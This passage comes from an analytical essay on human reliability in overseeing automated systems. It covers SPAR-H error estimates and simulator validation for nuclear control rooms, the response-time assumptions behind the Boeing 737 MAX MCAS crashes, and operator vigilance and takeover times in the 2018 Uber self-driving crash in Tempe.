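| Second crew, diagnosis | 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Second crew, action | 0.001 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.006 |

Adding the failure probabilities for diagnosis and action gives a total of 0.00055, or about 1 in 1,800, for the first crew and 0.206, or about 1 in 5, for the second. The second crew still passes the time comparison because it has 35 minutes and needs 34, so an action can pass that comparison and still have a high estimated chance of failure.

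Suppose the second crew also has poor displays, which have a multiplier of 10. The basic formula would now give a probability of 2 for diagnosis, which is impossible. Three multipliers are above 1, so the analyst uses the corrected formula and gets 0.67. With the action included, the total is about 0.73.

The rule of three can lower the estimated probability of failure when conditions get worse. A crew with no procedure and poor displays has two adverse factors, so the basic formula gives 0.01 × 50 × 10 = 5 for diagnosis, which an analyst can only treat as certain failure. If the crew is also under high stress, the corrected formula applies and gives 0.91.

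The adjustment for earlier failures matters when a second check is meant to catch what the first one missed, because people who have misread a situation once tend to misread it again. If the first crew's two attempts were independent, the chance of failing twice would be 0.00055 × 0.00055, or about 1 in 3 million. When analysts judge the dependence between attempts to be high, they calculate the chance that the second fails once the first has failed as (1 + P) ÷ 2, which is almost exactly a half, so the second attempt only halves the risk.

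### Testing real crews in a simulator

Before accepting a design, the NRC expects the company to test it with operators in a simulator. This *integrated system validation* covers the people, equipment, software and procedures together. It must also check the risk assessment's assumptions about the important actions.

Much of the NRC's guidance on these tests is meant to stop a company from making them too easy. The people who run the tests must never have worked on the design. The participants should be representative operators, so the company may not use its own designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews it knows to be especially good. Participants receive the same kind of training as the plant's staff until their performance stops improving, but they do not rehearse the test scenarios. The company must also test the smallest crew it plans to have on shift.

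The simulator closely reproduces the control room, including the lighting, the noise and the delay before readings reach the screen. Each crew gets a similar mix of scenarios, in varying order. The company measures how the plant behaves, whether the crew complete their tasks, how well they understand the situation and how heavy their workload is. The NRC wants operators to have enough work to stay vigilant, but not so much that it overburdens them.

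For each measure, the company states what result is acceptable and whether the measure decides if the design passes or only helps to explain what happened. If a crew misses a pass/fail criterion, the company has to resolve the problem before the design is accepted. It also has to allow a margin of error, because performance in the real plant may vary more than in the test.

A simulator shows whether people respond to a planted problem, much like a test that inserts known errors into a reviewer's work. It is less informative about whether operators would be willing to act in a real plant. Participants may try especially hard because they know someone is watching, and the NRC notes that a test may lack the conflicts between productivity and safety that occur in real operations. For example, shutting down a simulated reactor doesn't lose anyone money.

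### How the predictions compared with real crews

Two large studies compared analysts' predictions with what crews did in simulators. The first, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014), used the Halden reactor project's research simulator in Norway and involved 14 licensed crews and organisations from ten countries. An independent group of experts compared the predictions with the results for nine actions after a burst steam generator tube and four after a loss of feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil. The study assessed 14 applications of human reliability methods, two of which used SPAR-H.

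*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the estimates were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another, and that the results varied by a factor of nearly a thousand. With one exception, only one team applied each method, so it was hard to tell whether differences came from the method or the analysts.

*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a second study that could better separate the two. Four crews of five licensed operators worked on an American plant's training simulator. Nine teams of analysts made predictions. Two teams used each of four methods, including SPAR-H, and the ninth team used a hybrid. The analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the training staff. The researchers obtained results for four actions.

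| Accident | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water and of seal water for the reactor's pumps | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| Loss of feedwater followed by a burst tube, action 1C | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| Loss of feedwater followed by a burst tube, action 1A | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| Burst tube without complications | 0 of 3 | Easy |

The study counted a crew as failing if it missed a defined criterion, often a time limit. Some criteria were stricter than those in ordinary risk assessments, so a failure did not necessarily mean damage to the reactor.

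Most methods ranked the actions correctly, except that they did not always order the two hardest correctly. For most actions, teams using the same method gave estimates within about a factor of ten of each other, though SPAR-H was less consistent than the other three methods. All the teams identified the easiest action, but their estimates of its chance of failure varied considerably.

The most worrying result was that many teams underestimated the difficulty of the hardest action, at which every crew failed. Liao and colleagues think these teams either did not examine the scenario closely enough or drew the wrong conclusions from their interviews with plant staff. More detailed analysis tended to improve teams' understanding of how a scenario would unfold, but it did not always improve their estimates.

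Testing four crews can expose some bad estimates. If an action's true chance of failure were 0.1, four independent crews would all fail only once in 10,000 tests. Crews at one plant share their training and procedures, so they are not fully independent, but an estimate of 0.1 would still be very hard to defend if all four failed. Four successes are much weaker evidence, because even if crews fail one time in five, there is a 41% chance that all four will succeed. Directly checking a probability like the first crew's 0.00055 would take thousands of runs.

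Both studies also tested people who knew that something had gone wrong. The international study covered control room actions after an event such as a burst tube had begun, with the reactor at full power. We cannot infer from its results how well the same operators would notice a small fault on a quiet night when no alarm sounds.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

A figure such as 0.206 depends heavily on the ratings the analyst chooses. If a second analyst rates the poorly trained crew's experience as "nominal" instead of "low", the estimated chance of a wrong diagnosis falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Similarly, if an analyst decides that diagnosis typically takes 40 minutes instead of 25, the well-trained crew no longer has ample time, and its estimated chance of a wrong diagnosis rises tenfold. Liao and colleagues found that such decisions were a major source of disagreement between analysts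 using the same method.

In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) noted that the method's main documents did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. They traced most of them to THERP, an older method for predicting human error. This makes the multipliers less arbitrary than they look, but it doesn't show that they suit a modern digital control room.

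Defenders can reply that the main use of these numbers is to find and rank weaknesses. For the second crew, raising training to a normal level would reduce the total chance of failure from 0.206 to 0.022, while removing the stress would reduce it only to 0.103. A manager can conclude that training should come first without believing the exact figures. Diagnosis would remain a bigger problem than action even if its base probability were ten times too high. The US study supports this use of the method, since most teams got the order of difficulty right.

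This seems right for deciding what to improve, but some decisions need more than a ranking. A company choosing between a crew and an automatic valve has to know whether the crew fails more often than the valve, and it can't learn that from a ranking of human actions. A dangerous action may also look acceptable if analysts' estimates of the probability of failure are far too low in the hardest cases. Under NUREG-0711, the actions in the accident analyses go on the list whatever their estimated probability and are tested with crews, which reduces this danger.

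### Remote operators and AI advisers

Researchers are now adapting these methods to operators who supervise automated machines from a distance. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) apply performance shaping factors to people in a control room who assist driverless cars. They treat the operator and the automated driver as a team and look for factors that affect each. For example, an operator's attention corresponds roughly to how the car's computer divides its resources. They also propose new factors for the car, such as "system maturity", which covers the data and testing behind it and the conditions in which it is approved to drive.

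Several of the familiar factors are worse for the remote operator. The operator sees the road only through the car's sensors, the connection may be slow, and switching between vehicles makes each task harder. The paper identifies these influences but includes no multipliers, error probabilities or tests with operators. Correa-Jullian and colleagues expect data from driverless services to help define the operators' role as those services grow.

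The time comparison also applies to remote work. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that it can take 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. They drew on accidents, published research and discussions with experts, so the figure is a rough guide, not a measured average. Ten minutes would be acceptable for the burst tube, but for a driverless car only if it can stop somewhere safe and wait, which it can't do on a railway crossing.

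SPAR-H would be awkward to apply to a control room where an AI system suggests diagnoses, because none of its eight factors concerns how much operators trust a machine. An analyst might count a good AI system as a good display and multiply the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 0.5. But when the system's advice is wrong, it is a misleading display, with a multiplier of 50. The estimate changes by a factor of 100 depending on whether the advice is right, and SPAR-H has no step for estimating how often it is. In the US study, Liao and colleagues saw analysts stretch their methods to cover influences that the standard factors left out, and each team did so differently. A company could learn more by running simulations in which the AI system's advice is wrong, counting how many crews follow it and measuring how long the others take to reject it.

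## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots expected to respond within seconds

Before airlines flew the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing tested in a simulator whether pilots could cope if an automatic system pushed the nose down by mistake, and concluded that they could. The simulated failure was simpler than the one pilots later faced. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Authorities then grounded the 737 MAX worldwide.

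### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is already high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to offset the engines' effect.

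MCAS moves the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Setting the stabilizer's angle is called trimming, and a well-trimmed aircraft flies steadily without much force on the controls. The pilot's control column moves only the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabilizer. A pilot can still fly a badly trimmed aircraft, but has to keep pulling on the column.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in September 2019, describes the original design of MCAS. The system operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps, the wing panels used for take-off and landing, fully retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either was enough to make MCAS trim the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control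 wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

Pilots could also use two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled their own electric trim, so they had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand. It was therefore much better to trim the aircraft electrically before disconnecting the motor.

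During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the rate of movement as 0.27 degrees a second, so a movement of 0.6 degrees takes about two seconds and one of 2.5 degrees takes about nine. The shorter movement would have ended before most pilots could react, but during the longer one, each second of delay left the aircraft further out of trim.

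### Where the assumed response time came from

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, a rating below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This rating meant Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous failure analyses that the two higher ratings require, as AirInsight reported from the Indonesian findings. In 2016, after the change to MCAS, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and Boeing kept the rating.

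The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it with the controls without exceptional skill or strength, and trim away the extra force. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes disconnecting the motor.

Boeing expected pilots to recognise the failure within one second and react within three more, according to ThePrint. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) puts the figure at three seconds, which may count only the reaction. After four seconds, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer by about 1.1 degrees, less than half its limit.

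The NTSB traced the assumption of a prompt response to guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Under the FAA's flight test guide, manufacturers are to assume that a pilot who feels heavy control forces will take "immediate action" to reduce them. The passage does not specify a number of seconds or cite any measurements of pilots. According to DW, Indonesian investigators found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.

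Long experience also supported the assumption, but on aircraft with different controls. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) explains that on every earlier Boeing, pulling back on the column was enough to stop a runaway stabilizer. MCAS overrode this protection, so a pilot's natural first reaction no longer stopped the movement. The pilot also had to use the trim switches within the same few seconds.

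### What the simulator tests left out

In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have. Pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and feel the column get heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate causes such as a false sensor reading.

In a real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It distorts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which triggers messages that the two sides disagree. The tests therefore showed whether pilots could deal with one fairly clear problem, but not whether they could pick it out from several others.

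Some of these alerts also call for different responses. The stall warning procedure includes gently lowering the nose, while the unreliable airspeed procedure has pilots set a fixed nose-up angle and engine power, and neither procedure deals with the stabilizer. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

The choice of pilots for tests matters too. HeraldNet's *Safety board* reported a suggestion that they include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. The nuclear industry's rule against testing a control room with especially good crews has the same purpose.

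### Lion Air flight 610

The day before the accident, engineers in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal this. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker ran throughout and MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew disconnected the trim motor, trimmed with the manual wheel and landed safely. According to ThePrint, they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, or 55 times the assumed four seconds.

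They reported several faults after landing, but did not mention the stick shaker or that they had disconnected the motor. The alert for disagreement between the two sensors was not available on this aircraft. A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning. The table follows the timeline of Indonesia's accident investigator, KNKT, and gives times in minutes and seconds from when the stick shaker started.

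| Time | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:09 | Airspeed readings disagree | First officer asks about returning; captain does not answer |
| 0:37 | Altitude readings disagree | First officer reports it, then asks air traffic control for the altitude |
| 1:02 | Stick shaker continues | Captain asks for the memorised airspeed steps; first officer does not respond |
| 1:58 | Flaps are up; nose-down trim runs for 10 seconds | Captain orders flaps out, then trims nose up |
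| 3:30 | Flaps are out | Captain asks for the airspeed checklist; first officer starts reading it 72 seconds later |
| 4:52 | Flaps are up again; MCAS resumes | Captain counters 21 activations in a little over five minutes |
| 10:13 | Aircraft is still controllable | Captain asks first officer to take over |
| 10:25 | MCAS trims nose down for 8 seconds | First officer trims nose up for 1 second |
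| 11:08 | MCAS trims nose down again | First officer pulls with a force of 93 pounds (42 kg) |
| 11:19 | Recording ends | |

The captain had also disabled MCAS by extending the flaps, probably without knowing it. The flaps were later retracted, and the cockpit voice recorder captured no discussion of this.

Recovery remained physically possible for most of the flight. While the captain was trimming, the stabilizer stayed fairly close to its take-off setting, and disconnecting its motor would have stopped MCAS. After the first officer took over, MCAS trimmed nose down for a total of 23 seconds over four activations, while the first officer trimmed nose up for only 10 seconds. The pull on the column reached 65 pounds about 40 seconds before the recording ended, and 12 seconds later it reached 82 pounds. The first officer then said the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to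 air traffic control, replied that it was okay.

The crew lacked opportunity mainly because they lacked information. Neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS, and no alert pointed to the stabilizer. The previous crew's report did not mention that disconnecting the stabilizer motor had worked. Air traffic controllers, who knew only of a flight control problem, kept giving the aircraft new headings while the first officer was trying to read the checklist.

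The crew also had gaps in capacity. The first officer did not perform the memorised steps and at first said that the airspeed checklist did not exist. Instructors had noted difficulty with manual flying in 2016 and a wrong understanding of stall recovery in 2017. Both pilots had more than 5,000 flying hours and had passed their latest checks. But the captain handed over control of an aircraft that needed constant trimming, and KNKT's timeline does not show that he explained this to the first officer.

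### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to disconnect the trim motor and leave it disconnected. The NTSB later said that Boeing had given all MAX operators information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, noted that Ethiopian Airlines distributed this information only through Logipad, a system that could not confirm that crews had read and understood it.

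The times below again run from the start of the stick shaker, using the Ethiopian bureau's timeline.

| Time | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:12 | Stick shaker and a caution light are on | Captain tries to engage the autopilot, and tries again 5 seconds later |
| 0:39 | Autopilot engages, then lowers the nose because of a false minimum speed | Captain orders flaps up |
| 1:16 | Autopilot is off and flaps are up; MCAS trims nose down for 9 seconds | Captain pulls with about 90 pounds (41 kg), then trims nose up for 2 seconds |
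| 1:38 | MCAS activates again | Captain trims nose up for 9 seconds |
| 1:54 | Stabilizer is still far out of trim | Crew disconnect the motor |
| 2:37 | Overspeed warning starts | Both pilots pull at times |
| 3:05 | Speed is above the limit | First officer tries the manual wheel and says it is not working |
| 4:27 | Motor is connected again | Crew make two brief nose-up trim inputs |
| 4:37 | MCAS trims nose down for 5 seconds | Crew cannot hold the nose up |
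| 5:00 | Recording ends | |

This crew disconnected the motor 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, far sooner than the Lion Air crew that survived, but they had not yet trimmed the aircraft. The first activation had moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units (one unit is about one degree), and it was at only 2.3 when they disconnected the motor. The captain had undone the second activation, which moved the stabilizer by about 1.9 units, with nine seconds of electric trimming. At the same rate, about 11 more seconds would have undone the first.

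From that point on, the crew pulled with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg) for two and a half minutes to hold the nose up. The nose rose when both pilots pulled but fell when only one did, so the aircraft lost height if either stopped to use the radio or turn the wheel. The engines stayed at take-off power, and as the speed increased, the forces on both the column and the wheel increased too.

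Reconnecting the motor restored the electric trim, but it also allowed MCAS to act again. The crew trimmed only briefly before the next activation, and in three and a half seconds the nose dropped from slightly above level to almost 8 degrees below.

The pilots mainly lacked the physical opportunity to recover the aircraft. After they disconnected the motor, none of their controls would easily have brought it back into trim. The stick shaker and false readings had also taken up much of their attention in the first minute. Unlike the Lion Air pilots, they may have known about MCAS, because their airline had received information about it.

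The captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX, and the first officer had 361 hours in total. The BEA found that the crew did not complete the procedures for a stall warning or unreliable airspeed, kept trying to engage the autopilot, and never reduced engine power. It thought the first officer had been overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. The emergency caused some of this, but reducing power is a basic skill and would have made the control forces more manageable.

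### Whether better-trained crews would have coped

The Ethiopian bureau named only MCAS as the probable cause. The BEA argued that the crew's actions and poor coordination had also contributed, particularly before MCAS first activated. The NTSB (2022) published its comments separately after the bureau left them out of the final report. These critics still faulted the aircraft. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, had no doubt that MCAS played a major role.

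There is good evidence that a better-prepared crew could have survived either flight. An earlier crew on the Lion Air aircraft survived the same sensor fault without knowing about MCAS. The captain of the accident flight countered MCAS 21 times in a row. The BEA reports that crews in later simulator sessions found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed. But those crews were taking part in an accident investigation, so the failure probably surprised them less.

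This evidence supports better training but not the assumption behind Boeing's hazard rating. The NTSB examined all three flights and found that none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. If nine in ten crews normally responded that way, three in a row would fail to do so only about once in 1,000 times. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, since two of the flights became known because they crashed, and a crew that stopped MCAS at once might have attracted little attention. Even so, the crew that saved its aircraft took minutes to stop MCAS, rather than the seconds Boeing had assumed.

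The rating was also supposed to be valid for ordinary licensed pilots. All four pilots in the two accidents were qualified to fly the aircraft. If they needed more training than their licences required, either the training rules or the safety assessment had to change. Boeing's assessment had not identified any need for extra training.

### What regulators changed

In its 2019 report, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to recheck every safety assessment that assumed an immediate and correct response from pilots, taking into account all the alerts that could appear at the same time. It asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and write those methods into its rules. It also called for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent, and for the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem.

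An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reviewed the 737 MAX's certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that the FAA's certification staff included very few specialists in how people and machines work together, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet*.

The changes to the MAX itself mostly reduced what pilots have to do. The safety issues the FAA (2022) reviewed included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated activations and the amount of trim it could apply. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot apply more trim than pilots can counter with the column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again from November 2020 and required pilots to complete simulator training before flying it.

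The rules for new aircraft changed more slowly. A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. In September 2024, an FAA rule set common criteria for safety assessments across an airliner's systems, but it does not specify how many seconds manufacturers should assume a pilot needs to respond. The rule applies to new applications for certification, so most airliners flying in 2025 and 2026, including the MAX, were approved under the older rules.

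## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a driver paid to watch

The problem for an operator in a self-driving test car is usually that almost nothing happens, whereas the 737 MAX pilots had several alarms to sort out and an aircraft that was hard to hold level. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The 44-year-old operator in the driver's seat was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The main account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's sensor data, video from a camera facing the operator, and phone records.

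### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman about 350 feet (107 m) ahead; software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Classification changes to unknown object, assumed stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Classification changes back to vehicle | Still looking down |
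| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classification changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; software registers an emergency but holds back the brakes | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
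| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Starts to steer left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path from its classification and previous positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. It treated an unknown object with no history as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to predict any movement, it predicted that she would continue along the next lane. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

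### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a very abrupt change in braking or braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over.

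After that second, the software braked hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. In Tempe the alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet (3.6 m) from the woman, more than five seconds after the radar first detected her.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for handling competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. In the simulations, Volvo's system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

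Uber solved both technical problems after the crash, so its cars could have had this second layer of protection. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking and made the software keep an object's previous positions. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other hazards, because engineers had revised it with this crash in mind.

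### From two people to one

Until autumn 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber combined the jobs after installing a tablet that made recording simpler, and said this let it put more test cars on the road. The remaining operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

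The second person could also watch the road and, as the NTSB pointed out, their presence reminded the driver what the job was. Suppose each operator is distracted 5% of the time and 40 cars, the number Uber kept in Tempe, are on the road. With one operator in each car, the chance that at least one car has nobody watching at a given moment is 87%. With two in each, it is about 10% if their lapses are independent. Their lapses would not be fully independent, since two people can distract each other, but a colleague's presence also makes it much harder for an operator to watch television.

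Uber could check how well its operators watched the road. Every test car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine.

The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. An operator could do well on all three without watching the road much.

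### What the clock experiments measured

Research on this kind of watching goes back to the Second World War. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why the British air force's trained radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the test Mackworth designed. A pointer moved around a blank white dial, one step a second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

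Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In later experiments, this decline, called the vigilance decrement, was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. Mackworth also tried two ways of encouraging people who watched without a break. Some received a phone message after an hour urging them to try harder, and their detection rate rose sharply. Others saw a second display on which an aircraft entered a "danger zone", where they had been told to expect more signals, but this made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, concludes that interruptions and feedback on performance helped but urging people to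 be especially attentive did not, which suggests that the interruption from the phone call mattered more than the message.

Uber recommended that operators take a break every 2.5 hours but required one only after 4.5 hours of continuous driving. After the crash, it required one after two hours in the driver's seat, the length of Mackworth's longest session.

The experiments probably understate one difficulty of the job, because people are worse at detecting signals that occur less often. Mackworth's pointer skipped 36 times an hour. Real emergencies were far less common for the operator in Tempe, who had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the software driving.

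Researchers still disagree about what causes the decrement. In the terms used earlier for Ana and Ben, the reviewers of benefit letters, watchers may become less able to tell signals from background (a lower d') or more reluctant to report them (a higher c). The National Academies found that in many studies only the reluctance increased, perhaps because people learned how rare the signals were. *The vigilance decrement* adds a third possible cause, that people stop attending for a while because they look away, daydream or fall asleep. During these lapses they report neither real signals nor false ones, so the results are hard to tell apart from those of a mixture of the other two causes. This third cause matters most for a driver, since someone who isn't looking at the road will miss even an obvious hazard.

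### Complacency needs a competing task

Mackworth's participants watched for the signals without help from a machine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people who had an automatic monitor to help them. Across two experiments, 40 participants used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, and participants had to catch those themselves.

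For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the routine's failures. When monitoring was the only task, people showed no such complacency and detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability varied or not.

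The result gives some support to the EDPS's advice to plant simulated faults, because people watched more closely when the automation's performance kept changing. A company can't make its cars drive badly on public roads, though it could on a closed track.

The result also complicates the usual explanation of the Tempe crash. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". But in the experiment, complacency appeared when participants had other required work. Uber's operator had only occasional notes to make on the tablet, and her main distraction was the phone she had brought with her. The experiment suggests that the phone accounted for much of her inattention, and that a dependable machine makes it easy to attend to something else. It doesn't show that a person with nothing else to do can't keep watch for half an hour.

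### Neglecting a duty or failing at an impossible one

The evidence that the operator neglected her duty is strong. Uber banned phones and treated their use as grounds for dismissal. Her three-week training included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and impairment. She spent nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads (34%) looking down towards where she had put her phone. One look lasted 26.5 seconds. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

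The driver told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

Detection fell by about 10 percent in Mackworth's clock test. That is serious for an air force hunting submarines, but it is a much smaller lapse than not looking at the road for a third of a trip. Shalev concludes from the test that people cannot maintain performance over long periods. This is true of their best performance, but it does not show that nobody could have watched the road for most of a 39-minute drive.

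The argument against the job is stronger when applied to all of Uber's operators. The company employed 254 in Tempe alone and needed each of them to stay alert through uneventful shifts with no one beside them. Although it rarely checked, it had already caught 18 people using phones. Uber could be fairly sure that some operators would be distracted when the software failed, even if it could not know which ones.

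If we judge by what a fresh and equally skilled person would have done in the same seat, this was a failure of willingness, because that person would probably have seen the woman and braked. We can be less confident of that if the person had been doing the job alone for months. The operator's own choices largely explain why she was not looking, but they do not explain why Uber made its safety arrangements depend on her looking, or why the car had no other protection when she wasn't.

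### How long it takes to regain control

An alert can bring back a driver's attention only if it comes early enough. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves under some conditions and alert the driver to take over when the system reaches its limits. It defines takeover time as the time from the alert to the driver's first conscious action. Researchers generally identify that action as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

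The best overall figure for takeover time that Liang and colleagues found comes from Zhang and colleagues, who analyzed 520 takeover cases. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers were faster, averaging 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues take this as a warning that driving simulator results may not carry over to real cars.

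Several conditions lengthen the takeover, as these examples from the review illustrate.

| Condition compared | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Light traffic and heavy traffic, young drivers with no other task | 2.58 s and 3.52 s |
| Younger and older drivers, both reading | 3.61 s and 4.33 s |
| Visual alert with vibration and visual alert alone, drivers watching a video | 1.88 s and 2.42 s |

Drivers also tend to respond more slowly when doing mentally demanding tasks, and they respond faster when the situation is urgent. The effect of age is uncertain, since another study found no significant difference. Response times vary between drivers even under the same conditions, with standard deviations of roughly one to two seconds, at least about as large as most of the differences in the table. A few drivers take much longer than average, and a car that allows only the average time will leave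 many drivers without enough.

Drivers given more time generally take over more slowly but better. Beyond a certain point, extra time hardly helps, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, though they say this approach needs more research.

These figures measure when a driver first acts, not when the driver understands the traffic again. That partly explains why they are much shorter than the 27 seconds that Biondi and colleagues reported for recovering from another task. The operator in Tempe turned the wheel about one second after looking up, which was quick by any of these standards. But she had looked up too late, and the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, which left no time to respond to it.

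### Partial automation and driver monitoring today

Millions of drivers now do a version of this job without pay or special training. Partial automation controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. Before the Tempe crash, the NTSB had found inattention and overreliance on such systems in fatal or serious crashes, including one in Williston, Florida, in 2016.

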